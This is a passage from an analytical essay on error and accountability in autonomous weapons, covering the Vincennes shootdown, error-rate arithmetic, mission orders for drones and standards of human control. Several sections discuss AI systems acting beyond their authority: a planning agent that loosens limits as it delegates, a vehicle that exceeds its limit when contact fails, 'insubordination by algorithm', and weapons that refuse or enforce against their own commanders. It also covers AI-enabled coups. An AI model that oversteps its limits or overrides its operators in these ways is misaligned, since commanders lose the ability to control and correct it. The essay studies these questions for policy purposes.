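The argument against a zero-defects standard justifies forgiving a mistake only if the army then learns from it. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) examined more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian harm from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. They knew of no US service member who had faced criminal punishment for such a strike.

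Near Raqqa, a task force saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, an ingredient in explosives. It hit a truck leaving the compound, thought it saw the cargo explode, and won approval to strike three buildings. Analysts later found no sign of ammonium nitrate and concluded that the place was more likely a cotton gin. They recommended no full investigation because it would not produce new lessons, so the military excused the mistake and gained nothing from it.

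### How far forgiveness went after the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The cruiser carried Aegis, a system that connects radar, computers and missiles. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used.

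According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), an operator then picked up a transponder code linked to Iranian military aircraft, possibly from another plane on the ground, and identified the Airbus as an F-14 fighter. The airliner did not answer repeated warnings, and a sailor in the air-defence team began to report, eventually by shouting, that it was descending towards the ship.

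In fact the airliner was climbing. Aegis had recorded this correctly, and the sailor's own display would have shown it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the most likely explanation for the error was "scenario fulfillment". Once the sailor was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously rejected information that didn't fit. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute for the decision itself.

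Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found no culpable conduct on board. He wrote that commanding officers in combat must act on the weight of the evidence and need "some latitude" to deal with uncertainty. This is a persuasive defence of Rogers's final decision, because his team had told him that a fighter was diving at his ship and he could not check every reading himself.

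It is less persuasive for the officer who advised Rogers on air threats. Crist noted that this officer passed on the report of a descent without checking the screen directly in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Crowe doubted that the altitude report settled the matter, whereas Crist thought it might have been pivotal. The first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, which left little time to reconsider. Even so, it is hard to call the officer's error reasonable when a glance at the screen would have prevented it.

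The officer was Lieutenant Commander Lustig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. He received a letter of censure, the only penalty anyone had proposed to keep, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn.

Crowe also counted the gunboat battle among the problems that Rogers "could not control or discount". But Rogers had decided to go after the boats, because his helicopter reported being under fire. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* records that the Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters when it opened fire on them, and the admiral who gave permission to fire did not know that. Rogers may have had good reasons for pursuing the boats, but he had more time for that decision than for the later one to fire on the airliner, and pursuing them helped create the pressure that excused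 him.

Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a senior decoration, when he left the ship in May 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*. The Black Vault's *Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* recounts that the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Latitude for a decision made in under a minute is sensible, but after the Vincennes shootdown it spread to slower decisions that did not need it.

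### What is left when the machine errs

Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported in 1988 that early findings blamed the operators and not Aegis. But the operators' errors were not entirely separate from the system's design. Crowe himself wanted the ship's large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that officers would not have to look back and forth between displays. Such a change can help the crew of every ship that carries the system.

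If the software had misread the altitude, it could not have been honest or reasonable, and no judge could have imagined herself in its position. It could not have gone to its commander and accepted the blame, as Ramos did.

Losing an explanation matters less than it first appears because, as Filler points out, human decisions under stress have always been opaque. In the Vincennes case, investigators had the sailor's testimony, the data tapes and a psychiatrist's help, and still could not fully reconcile what he reported with what Aegis recorded.

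Armies tolerate honest mistakes because people who fear punishment hide them and stop taking initiative. That reason doesn't apply to a target-recognition program, since the threat of withdrawal doesn't affect how it works. The army therefore doesn't need to make allowances for the munition's errors, and only has to decide whether to keep using it.

The people who rely on the munition still have a claim to some latitude. An operator with ten seconds to abort an attack is in something like Rogers's position. The official who approved the weapon's error rate was not under that pressure and should have to show what the trials covered. Elected leaders may accept a higher or lower error rate than their generals advise, under the principle that civilians have a right to be wrong.

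The army also gains, because testers can show software the same scene thousands of times, count its errors and send one correction to every copy, which they can't do with a tired sailor. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because the military and Congress would then share evidence about where a system can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail. But someone has to do the testing, and the Pentagon has cut its test office.

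### What a 2 percent error rate means

A single accuracy figure can mislead the people who approve a weapon. Suppose a drone searches an area containing 100 military objects and 9,900 civilian ones. Its software detects 95 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian ones.

The software will correctly flag 95 of the 100 military objects and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 civilian ones, or 2 percent. Only about a third of the 293 flagged objects are military, so if the drone attacks everything the software flags, roughly two out of three attacks will hit something civilian. Yet a seller could truthfully advertise that the software classifies almost 98 percent of all the objects correctly.

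The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of military objects among everything in the area. If *p* is that share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false positives, the share of flagged objects that really are military is:

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With the same software, the result changes dramatically with the base rate.

| Military objects among 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged objects that are military |
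|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 200 | 5% |

A weapon can therefore become more dangerous to civilians as it destroys its intended targets. Once most of the enemy's vehicles are gone, most of what it flags as enemy vehicles will be something else, even though the software has not changed. So an error rate that officials accepted for the first week of a war may be indefensible by the third month.

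Reducing false positives makes a flagged object much more likely to be military. If the software wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of civilian objects, it makes about ten such errors while still finding 95 real targets, so about nine in ten flagged objects are military. But this requires a twentyfold reduction in the false positive rate. Engineers can often achieve part of that reduction by having the software flag only objects with the highest confidence scores, but it will then miss more real targets. A commander whose troops are under rocket fire may prefer to accept more false positives in order to miss fewer targets.

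Establishing a rate that low also takes a lot of testing. A statistical rule of thumb is that if testers show the software *n* independent civilian objects and it flags none, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of 0.1 percent, they need to test around 3,000 civilian objects without a false positive, and the objects must resemble those where the weapon will fly.

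The commander partly controls the base rate by choosing the area. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian test about two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", the drones' maker said of the chosen area. False positives hardly matter in a field that holds only enemy soldiers. The risk of killing anyone else then depends on the judgment of whoever decided that the field held only enemy soldiers, and on how recently they checked.

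### A hundred crews and a hundred drones

Two forces can make the same number of mistakes on average but carry very different risks. Suppose 100 human crews each attack one target, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong thing. On average, two crews will err, and the chance that more than five will is about 1 in 65. The chance that all 100 will err is 0.02 to the 100th power, which is effectively zero.

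Suppose the crews are replaced with 100 drones that all run the same model. If there is a 2 percent chance that conditions that day will make the model fail, then either every drone fails or none does. The average is again two errors, but there is now a one-in-fifty chance of 100 wrongful attacks in a single operation.

| | 100 independent crews | 100 drones with one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 2 | 2 |
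| Chance of no errors | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of 100 errors | Practically zero | 2% |

An official who looks only at the average will see no difference. The drones will even seem better for a while, because 49 operations in 50 will go perfectly, and a short trial could easily end before the flaw appears.

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the central difference between human and machine error is that copies of a program share its flaws. People in the same situation tend to reach different conclusions, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. As an example of a shared flaw, he describes eight F-22 fighters that crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. All of their onboard computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed how crossing the date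 line would affect the software, even though everybody knew the line was there.

Real crews are less independent than in the arithmetic, because their members read the same intelligence and share the same fears. Before the Vincennes fired, three other members of the watch team supported the sailor's belief that the airliner was descending, and investigators could not tell whether they had reached it separately. Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners agreed too. Real drones also see different scenes and won't all fail at once. Crews are still more independent than drones, but the difference is one of degree.

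Commanders can limit the worst case without improving the software. If they launch ten drones and check the results before sending the next ten, a shared flaw can cause at most ten wrongful attacks. This works only if they can see what the drones hit. They could also mix models from different developers, though models trained on similar images may make the same mistakes.

Scharre recommends that militaries consider how much damage a weapon could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, which also targets radars, can fly for more than two and a half hours and search a far wider area, and its operators may be unable to recall it. If both weapons had the same seeker with the same flaw, the Harpy would have many more chances to find the wrong radar.

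### Could machines err less than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that robots could reduce civilian casualties, and he opposed an early ban in a 2015 article, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is surer of its target. It also feels no fear or anger. Arkin has argued that machines could also avoid scenario fulfilment, the human failing suspected of causing the false altitude reports on the Vincennes.

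Soldiers make more mistakes than critics of autonomous weapons sometimes assume, so they set a lower standard for comparison. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

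It is hard to say how much lower, because armed forces have measured their own errors badly. According to US military records, misidentification caused 4 percent of the cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria that the military accepted as credible. New York Times reporters who visited strike sites found that it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, Hathaway and Khan report. Showing that a drone errs less than a soldier requires reliable error rates for both, and an army that judges its strikes from overhead video will undercount the drone's mistakes as well as the soldier's.

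Arkin's claim about what machines could do is plausible for some tasks, but machines may be less reliable in places where nobody has tested them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Testing can make this problem worse. If engineers keep adjusting a model until it does well on a European range, it may do less well in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical scenes. Its operators may not notice, because they cannot easily check why it makes the decisions it does.

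Enemies will also try to deceive the machine. Scharre cites a study in which image-recognition networks classified wavy lines and static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools one drone can use it against every copy. The 2 percent in the worked example would then no longer hold, because it came from trials where nobody chose the hardest cases. An enemy can fool soldiers too, but the soldiers may become suspicious after the first decoy.

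An autonomous weapon can identify its target correctly and still kill the wrong people. In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental AI, with no link to an operator, flew towards propane tanks at a petrol station in the Zaporizhzhia region of Ukraine. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, given that the operators had chosen a category of target and not a victim. The software may have recognised the propane tanks correctly, and a test that counted only false positives would have missed the danger.

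Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He rejects them for close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. His own experience complicates the case for human judgment, since he had excellent soldiers and still got it wrong. He concedes that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, and he would use it to inform the decision but not to make it. The risk is automation bias, in which people defer too readily to the software. For now the evidence favours Arkin's position in uncluttered settings and Ramos's in close combat on the ground.

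### Whom people blame

Governments also have to consider which errors the public will tolerate. Psychologists have studied this by describing an accident to volunteers, varying whether a person or a machine caused it, and asking how much blame each deserves. Most of this work concerns cars and civilian robots.

Studies of whether people blame machines more than humans have had mixed results. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reviews a study in which people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to make the utilitarian choice, the one that does the most good overall. In another study, about bail decisions, people blamed human and AI decision-makers to a similar degree. Several studies found that people blame a machine more when it seems more autonomous.

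*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports three studies of crashes in which two drivers, human or machine, shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. In one type of case, the primary driver correctly kept the car on course and the secondary driver wrongly intervened. The researchers varied which driver was the machine to compare blame for the same error. Participants often blamed machines about as much as humans in the same role. But when a human and a machine both made errors, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame.

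Car crashes are a poor guide to how people will react when their own army kills foreigners, or when an enemy's drone kills their neighbours. If people did assign blame as they do after car crashes, an operator who failed to stop a drone's mistake would take blame that belonged partly to its developers. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) similarly warns that members of military teams that include AI may be unfairly blamed for civilian deaths, or blame themselves and suffer lasting moral injury, although the system gave them little chance to prevent the harm.

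The 2018 car studies also point to an incentive for designers, because people may prefer cars built so that most of the public will blame the machine after a crash. A defence ministry could similarly add or remove a weapon's human supervisor depending on who would take the blame.

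## Writing an order for a weapon that picks its own targets

Officials accept a weapon's error rate only for certain targets and terrain. The commander who writes the order for each mission has to keep the weapon within those conditions. Officers learn to write orders for people, so they leave out a lot that they trust the reader to fill in.

### What a subordinate adds to an order

A simple loitering munition does almost none of what a human officer does with an order. Suppose a major tells a lieutenant to patrol a riverbank overnight and stop enemy tanks from crossing. She interprets "tanks" to include the bridging vehicle they need to cross but not a burnt-out hull. Before leaving, she repeats the order in her own words so that the major can correct any misunderstanding, and from the bank she reports what she finds. If the tanks head for a ford downstream, she moves too, and she refuses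 if the major tells her to shoot villagers who may have guided them.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) ask which principles of mission command, as set out in the doctrine of NATO and five English-speaking countries, could apply to machines. They rule out mutual trust, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't return it. They answer "yes and no" for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative, depending on how complicated the task is. They consider machines well suited to accepting risk, since software can quantify it. That stretches the meaning of "accepting", because software only applies a threshold that somebody else chose, whereas a lieutenant risks her own life and has to live with the result.

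Newer software can interpret orders to some extent. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic 2026) describes a commander who tells an AI agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage. The agent, built on a large language model, could compare the camera feeds, notice a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and suggest a truck. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

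Davidovic objects that such agents take over interpretation and initiative from people. If the major's software interprets "tanks" to include a tracked armoured ambulance, the major did not make that choice and may not learn of it until afterwards.

In the chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, which shares its title with the later paper, Devitt (2023) expects orders for machines to be longer and more analytical than orders for people, listing many options and authorising particular responses to a range of situations. But detail can be dangerous. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. A munition can't abandon a plan that has stopped making sense, as a lieutenant could. The major can reduce this danger by making the order expire before much of it goes out of date.

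### Limits for one night's patrol

Suppose the major has no lieutenant to spare and sends six drones to the river instead. His battalion is withdrawing from the west bank, and the enemy is approaching from the east. At midnight, scouts reported no civilians on the east bank except around a ferry landing. The major might write this order.

| Limit | Wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enemy tanks from crossing until our battalion has withdrawn. | The operator continuing the patrol after it has lost its point |
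| Target type | Attack moving tanks and tracked troop carriers. Do not attack wheeled vehicles or people on foot. | Attacks on farm trucks, refugees and abandoned hulls |
| Area | Search a strip of the east bank 3 km long and 800 m deep. Stay 300 m away from the ferry landing. | A chase into the next village, or attacks on the battalion itself |
| Time | Patrol from 01:00 to 03:30. Cancel if the drones have not launched by 01:30. | Reliance on an old scouting report, or attacks on farmers at dawn |
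| Number of attacks | Send four drones with one warhead each and two unarmed scouts. | More than four wrongful attacks, whatever goes wrong with the software |
| Recall | Recall the drones if the battalion finishes early, if a ceasefire begins, or if they flag more than eight vehicles. | Needless attacks, and attacks during a burst of false positives |
| Loss of contact | After 60 seconds without contact, begin no new attack and fly to the recovery point. | Attacks that nobody can stop |

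The threshold is eight vehicles because intelligence officers expect at most eight tanks. If the drones flag twenty, the most likely explanation is that the software is wrong.

An order can restrict a machine only through conditions the machine can measure. A drone can check its position and the time quite accurately unless someone jams its navigation, and it can't fire a warhead it doesn't carry. It recognises tanks less reliably, and it may not recognise surrender at all, although the law forbids attacking a crew who have clearly given up. The lieutenant would see them climb out with their hands raised. The major can't write a usable rule for this, so he has to consider beforehand whether anyone is likely to surrender on that bank and, if so, keep the drones away.

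Limits on area and time multiply each other. Let *f* be the rate of false positives, *c* the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre in an hour, *A* the area and *T* the duration. The expected number of civilian vehicles that the drones wrongly flag is then:

*f* × *c* × *A* × *T*

If the software wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles and one such vehicle enters each square kilometre per hour, the expected number of false positives on the major's patrol is 0.02 × 1 × 2.4 × 2.5 = 0.12. The chance of at least one is about one in nine. If he doubles the area and lets the patrol run for ten hours, the expected number rises eightfold to 0.96, and the chance of at least one rises to about three in five. This second estimate still assumes night-time traffic, although a ten-hour patrol would run until late morning.

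The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but copies of the same software tend to fail together. The limit of four warheads covers that case because it holds even if every other assumption is wrong.

A commander will want to relax the rule on loss of contact more than any other. Under it, an enemy can stop the major's patrol by jamming the link, then cross the river. The original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from picking new targets after losing contact, but people buy autonomous weapons partly because they can keep operating without a link. If the major decides to let the drones keep attacking under jamming, he should write down that he chose this, and compensate by reducing the area and time in which they may attack.

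Commanders can also allow a weapon less autonomy than it is capable of. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Tan, that an operator still made the final decision on each attack.

### A field near Bakhmut

Some commanders have reportedly relied almost entirely on the area limit. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), operators in the deadly Ukrainian test near Bakhmut chose a field. Ten drones in a setting called "Terminator mode" then cut their communications link, searched with onboard AI and attacked without human input. The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and became public only in June 2026.

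The evidence is weak. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer with an interest in showing that such drones work. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim and officially prohibits the use of AI in the last stage of an interception. The attack also may not have been the first of its kind. Tan points to a 2021 UN report that Libyan government forces had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, operating without a data link, against retreating fighters. Some analysts considered those drones fully autonomous, but their manufacturer disputes this.

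If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the order fixed the area and the number of drones, and battery life limited how long they could operate. The order hardly limited the type of target, since he expected everything in the field to die. The plan included losing contact with the drones, after which no one could recall them.

Such an order is defensible only if only enemy fighters are in the area. Even then, the law protects the wounded, medics and anyone surrendering. Shelling a trench is lawful even though the artillery officer can't spare these people. But a drone, unlike a shell, has a camera image of the person it is about to hit, and a human pilot who saw raised hands in that image would have to call off the attack.

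The number of attacks is also unclear. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that the law of war treats each attack as the result of a discrete decision. If the launch was a single attack, somebody could have weighed the expected civilian harm once for the whole field, but if each dive was a separate attack, nobody weighed the harm from any of them at the time.

The operators of the Russian drone sent after propane tanks in the Zaporizhzhia region made the opposite choice: they specified a type of target and left the drone to pick the individual one. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered an Nvidia computer module from the wreck, with the object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable. Investigators can learn from such code what the drone was looking for, but not who decided that a petrol station was worth attacking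 or whether anyone considered the people nearby.

Often there will be even less evidence. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a link may leave neither operator logs nor video. The written order, kept at headquarters, may then be the only evidence of what anyone intended.

### Three standards for the human part

Governments, campaigners and scholars disagree about how much a person must do for an order like the major's to be enough. They use three similar phrases.

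The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Hepworth and colleagues find no settled definition but report four elements that recur in the literature. Operators need training and clear information, as well as a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Engineers must test the weapon until it is predictable and reliable, and somebody must be accountable at every stage of its life. The UN expert group on these weapons has moved to a related phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

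The major's patrol probably meets this standard while the link works. Once the enemy jams the link, he can no longer intervene, and people who accept the phrase may disagree about whether the limits he set earlier count as control. A strict reading would forbid any weapon to attack after losing contact, while a loose one would allow any weapon with a careful order.

The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately loose. Tan explains that the people who authorise and operate a weapon must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine, but need not control it constantly. The major could therefore argue that a short patrol over an empty bank needs little supervision, but the wording would also suit an officer with a much worse order. Small Wars Journal urges the Pentagon to spell out when a weapon may operate without a person in the loop, because the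 ambiguity is greatest under jamming.

Devitt prefers "meaningful human command", as do Hepworth and colleagues, though they develop the idea differently. On this view, a commander can be responsible for a machine without being able to steer it at every moment, just as she is responsible for a platoon out of radio range.

Devitt's model comes from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to tell doctors which treatments to give or withhold if the patients can no longer decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would authorise a machine's actions for a period when nobody can intervene. A team of lawyers, engineers and operational experts first rehearses the mission with the commander in simulation. The team slows the simulation down for fast weapons and speeds it up for slow ones, such as submarine drones on long voyages, so that people can follow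 each decision. The commander then signs a document that describes the machine, the terrain and weather in which its performance is assured, the authorised missions, and her goals and attitude to risk. The document also separates the functions the manufacturer is accountable for from the behaviour she is accountable for. When contact resumes, she receives a record of what the machine did.

A patient's directive carries less weight if the doctors withheld something. Devitt applies the same idea of consent to commanders, arguing that a commander who saw only selected information can't be fully responsible for what she signed. Devitt also argues that a state that considers an autonomous weapon justified should have to set out why in a directive, though she does not endorse any particular weapon.

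Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Researchers have found plenty of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve important outcomes, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations cover what happens. She replies that designers can limit a machine's functions, and that the machine will not depart from what the commander authorised. But the directives fail mostly because circumstances change, and following them exactly doesn't solve that problem. The major's 03:30 deadline is meant to reduce the risk that the machine follows an outdated directive.

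Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine more freedom. In their fictional example, a commander orders a driverless vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery under cover. The vehicle must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour during the journey and approves it.

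This behaviour, which they present as disciplined initiative, is sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming in an armed drone. The machine exceeded its limit just when nobody could correct it, and the commander approved this only afterwards. He could have ordered the vehicle to turn back, but no later order can undo a strike. When a weapon loses contact, it should be allowed to do less. Devitt's version is closer to that, because the machine may do only what the directive authorises.

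| Standard | Who holds it | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaign groups and many governments | Whether limits set before launch count as control once contact is lost |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The Pentagon | What level is appropriate for a given mission |
| Meaningful human command | Devitt; Hepworth and colleagues | What the machine should do when its limits conflict with the commander's purpose |

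### Generals who direct single strikes

All three standards assume that the commander who wrote the order is in charge, but modern communications make that less certain. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that a senior leader who can see the whole battlefield on a screen stops guiding the team like a coach and starts moving each piece like a chess player. Local commanders lose their freedom to decide, and the leader bypasses the staff officers whose advice might have prevented a mistake. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, trace the shrinking independence of military units back to the first radios on warships.

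Suppose a general is watching the river patrol's video feed and notices a truck on the east bank that he thinks belongs to an enemy commander. He tells the operator to attack it. The major's order forbids attacks on wheeled vehicles, partly because trucks use the ferry landing, but the general outranks the major and doesn't know about the ferry. If the strike kills passengers, the major will have signed the order for the patrol but neither made the decision to attack nor heard about it.

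Senior officers sometimes have good reasons to step in. They may have intelligence that the major lacks, and armies often require higher approval for strikes that could kill many civilians. An elected leader may want to decide personally on a strike that could widen a war. These interventions harm accountability when they leave no record. Anyone who changes the target, the area or the time should have to sign the change, and the officer whose order it alters should get a copy immediately.

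Autonomous weapons also let headquarters direct strikes without calling anyone. If a distant office edits the software's description of a tank or lowers the confidence needed for an attack, it changes every patrol in the theatre at once. The major's order would then mean something different, although nobody had changed its wording. He could guard against this by naming the software version in the order and refusing to launch with any other.

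Simonetti and Tripodi worry that leaders with such tools might start preventive wars simply because they can, though leaders started preventive wars long before they could watch the fighting live.

### Software that passes the order on

Orders can also change as they pass down the chain of command. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a machine that receives part of a mission, divides it up and delegates the pieces to other machines. Davidovic gives the example of an agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent might set separate goals for surveillance, identifying threats and intercepting them, then reorder those goals when a new radar track appears, without waiting for anyone. The Pentagon said in a January 2026 strategy that it wanted agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

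Suppose the major gives his order to a planning agent, which splits the riverbank among three swarms. It copies "no more than four attacks" into the instructions for each swarm, so the total limit becomes twelve. It changes "until our battalion has withdrawn" to "until 03:30", so when the battalion finishes withdrawing early, the attacks continue. A shorter version of the order for the smallest drones leaves out the ferry landing. The major sees none of these changes, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

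Computer security engineers have a rule for similar problems that a program may pass on only the permissions it holds, in equal or narrower form. Under that rule, the three swarms would have to share four warheads. The rule works best if the drones' flight and weapon controls enforce it, so that a planning agent cannot loosen a boundary however it interprets the mission. Blycha and colleagues propose records linking each group of drones to a commander, which would show afterwards where a limit disappeared.

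*The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) uses the term "insubordination by algorithm" for cases in which an AI system does something nobody programmed or expected and exceeds its commander's intent. The term is misleading because an insubordinate soldier understands an order and defies it. An agent told to stop tanks from crossing a river might attack the dam upstream, which its instructions did not rule out. Calling this insubordination shifts attention from the person who wrote the incomplete order.

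Davidovic concludes that some agents can't justifiably be used in lethal operations, particularly those that combine intelligence or manage battles. By the time a person sees a recommended target, the agent has already decided which sensors to trust and which contradictions matter, so the person's judgment comes too late to serve its purpose. She still considers a ban unrealistic.

Generals have always depended on staff officers to filter information, but a general can ask a staff officer what she left out, and she is held responsible if she was careless. Davidovic's argument is therefore convincing for agents that choose which targets people get to see. It is less convincing for a drone whose boundaries the agent cannot change. The agent may still choose badly, but only among moving vehicles on one strip of riverbank, and at most four times.

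### Orders that soldiers must refuse

Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, obeying an order excuses a war crime only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

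The best-known account of "manifestly unlawful" comes from an Israeli military court. On 29 October 1956, border police near the frontier with Jordan had orders to enforce a curfew from five in the afternoon and to shoot anyone outdoors after that. Many villagers from Kafr Qasim were at work in the fields and did not know the curfew had changed. The police killed nearly fifty as they came home, though some officers in neighbouring villages held their fire. In 1958 the court convicted several of the police responsible for the killings and ruled that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying above it like a black flag.

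The Kafr Qasim order would look ordinary in the format of the major's table. It sets a target type (any person), an area (the village) and a start time. A drone could carry it out exactly, and there would be no one to hold fire as the officers in the next village did.

Refusal can involve more than not firing. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley killed between 175 and 500 people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, most of them old men, women and children. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw it from the air. Probasco and Jang recount how he landed several times to help the villagers and argued with Calley, who outranked him and told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to get people out of a bunker and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on the villagers or on him. Calley later said he had been following his captain's orders.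 A court martial convicted him of murder in 1971, and an appeal court held that anyone of ordinary sense would have known such orders were unlawful.

Some fear that obedient machines would replace people like Thompson. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) warned that dictators could use robots against their own citizens without worrying that their troops might turn on them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies a broader version of the argument to coups. Seizing power by force has so far required many people to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. In August 1991, for example, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards. If weapons obeyed whoever was at the top of the chain of command, that person would not need to persuade such officers.

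This barrier can also be weak. Few of Calley's men refused his orders. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Army, declined to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him, and the 38th Army went in.

Today's autonomous weapons still need people to arm, transport and launch them, and any of those people can refuse. That check weakens as crews shrink, because a plotter would find it easier to replace three unwilling drone operators than an unwilling brigade.

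### Weapons that object

Some researchers propose building machines that refuse to act unlawfully. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that designers should make AI agents refuse to break the law, especially when the agents work for governments. They fear "AI henchmen" that would commit crimes for whoever instructs them. Ronald Arkin earlier designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the law of war and blocks any that break them.

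This is more realistic for some systems than for others. A munition that recognises a radar signal cannot detect that the radar is on a hospital roof. An agent that reads plain language could probably recognise an order to fire on parliament. It would have more trouble judging proportionality, on which experienced lawyers disagree, or recognising an illegal order given as a map boundary and a start time.

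Probasco and Jang imagine three roles for a drone above a future My Lai. As a tool, it would send the soldiers pictures or relay their messages. As a coach, it would tell them that the people below appear to be civilians and recommend that they stop, but they could ignore it. As an enforcer, it would force them to stop, in the extreme case by threatening to shoot. Some designs fall between coach and enforcer. If the drone reported ignored warnings to headquarters, for example, the soldiers could still disregard it but would face consequences.

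The objection to all such proposals is that a weapon that can refuse orders is itself outside its commander's control. Annett and Giordano insist that military operations need predictability, and a commander can't plan around drones that may decline to attack. Such a weapon could also defeat civilian control. If an elected government lawfully ordered its forces against an armed uprising, software that misclassified the order as a coup would block a decision made by the voters' representatives. Enemies would also exploit the weapon's ability to refuse, perhaps by painting red crosses on their ammunition trucks to prevent an attack.

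This objection is decisive against the enforcer, because a drone that threatens its own side's soldiers is another autonomous weapon choosing human targets, with its own error rate. The objection is much weaker against a drone that only withholds its own attack. If that drone wrongly holds fire, an enemy tank usually survives, and the army can send something else. But if a ship's gun wrongly holds fire against an incoming missile, the crew may die, so withholding fire suits deliberate attacks better than last-second defence.

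An army could keep its officers in command by letting them override the software when it rejects an order. Two named people would have to sign the override, ideally a commander and a military lawyer who doesn't report to him, and the system would send a record to an inspector outside both of their chains of command. A commander in a hurry could still attack, but he would know that the software had rejected the order and that others would find out.

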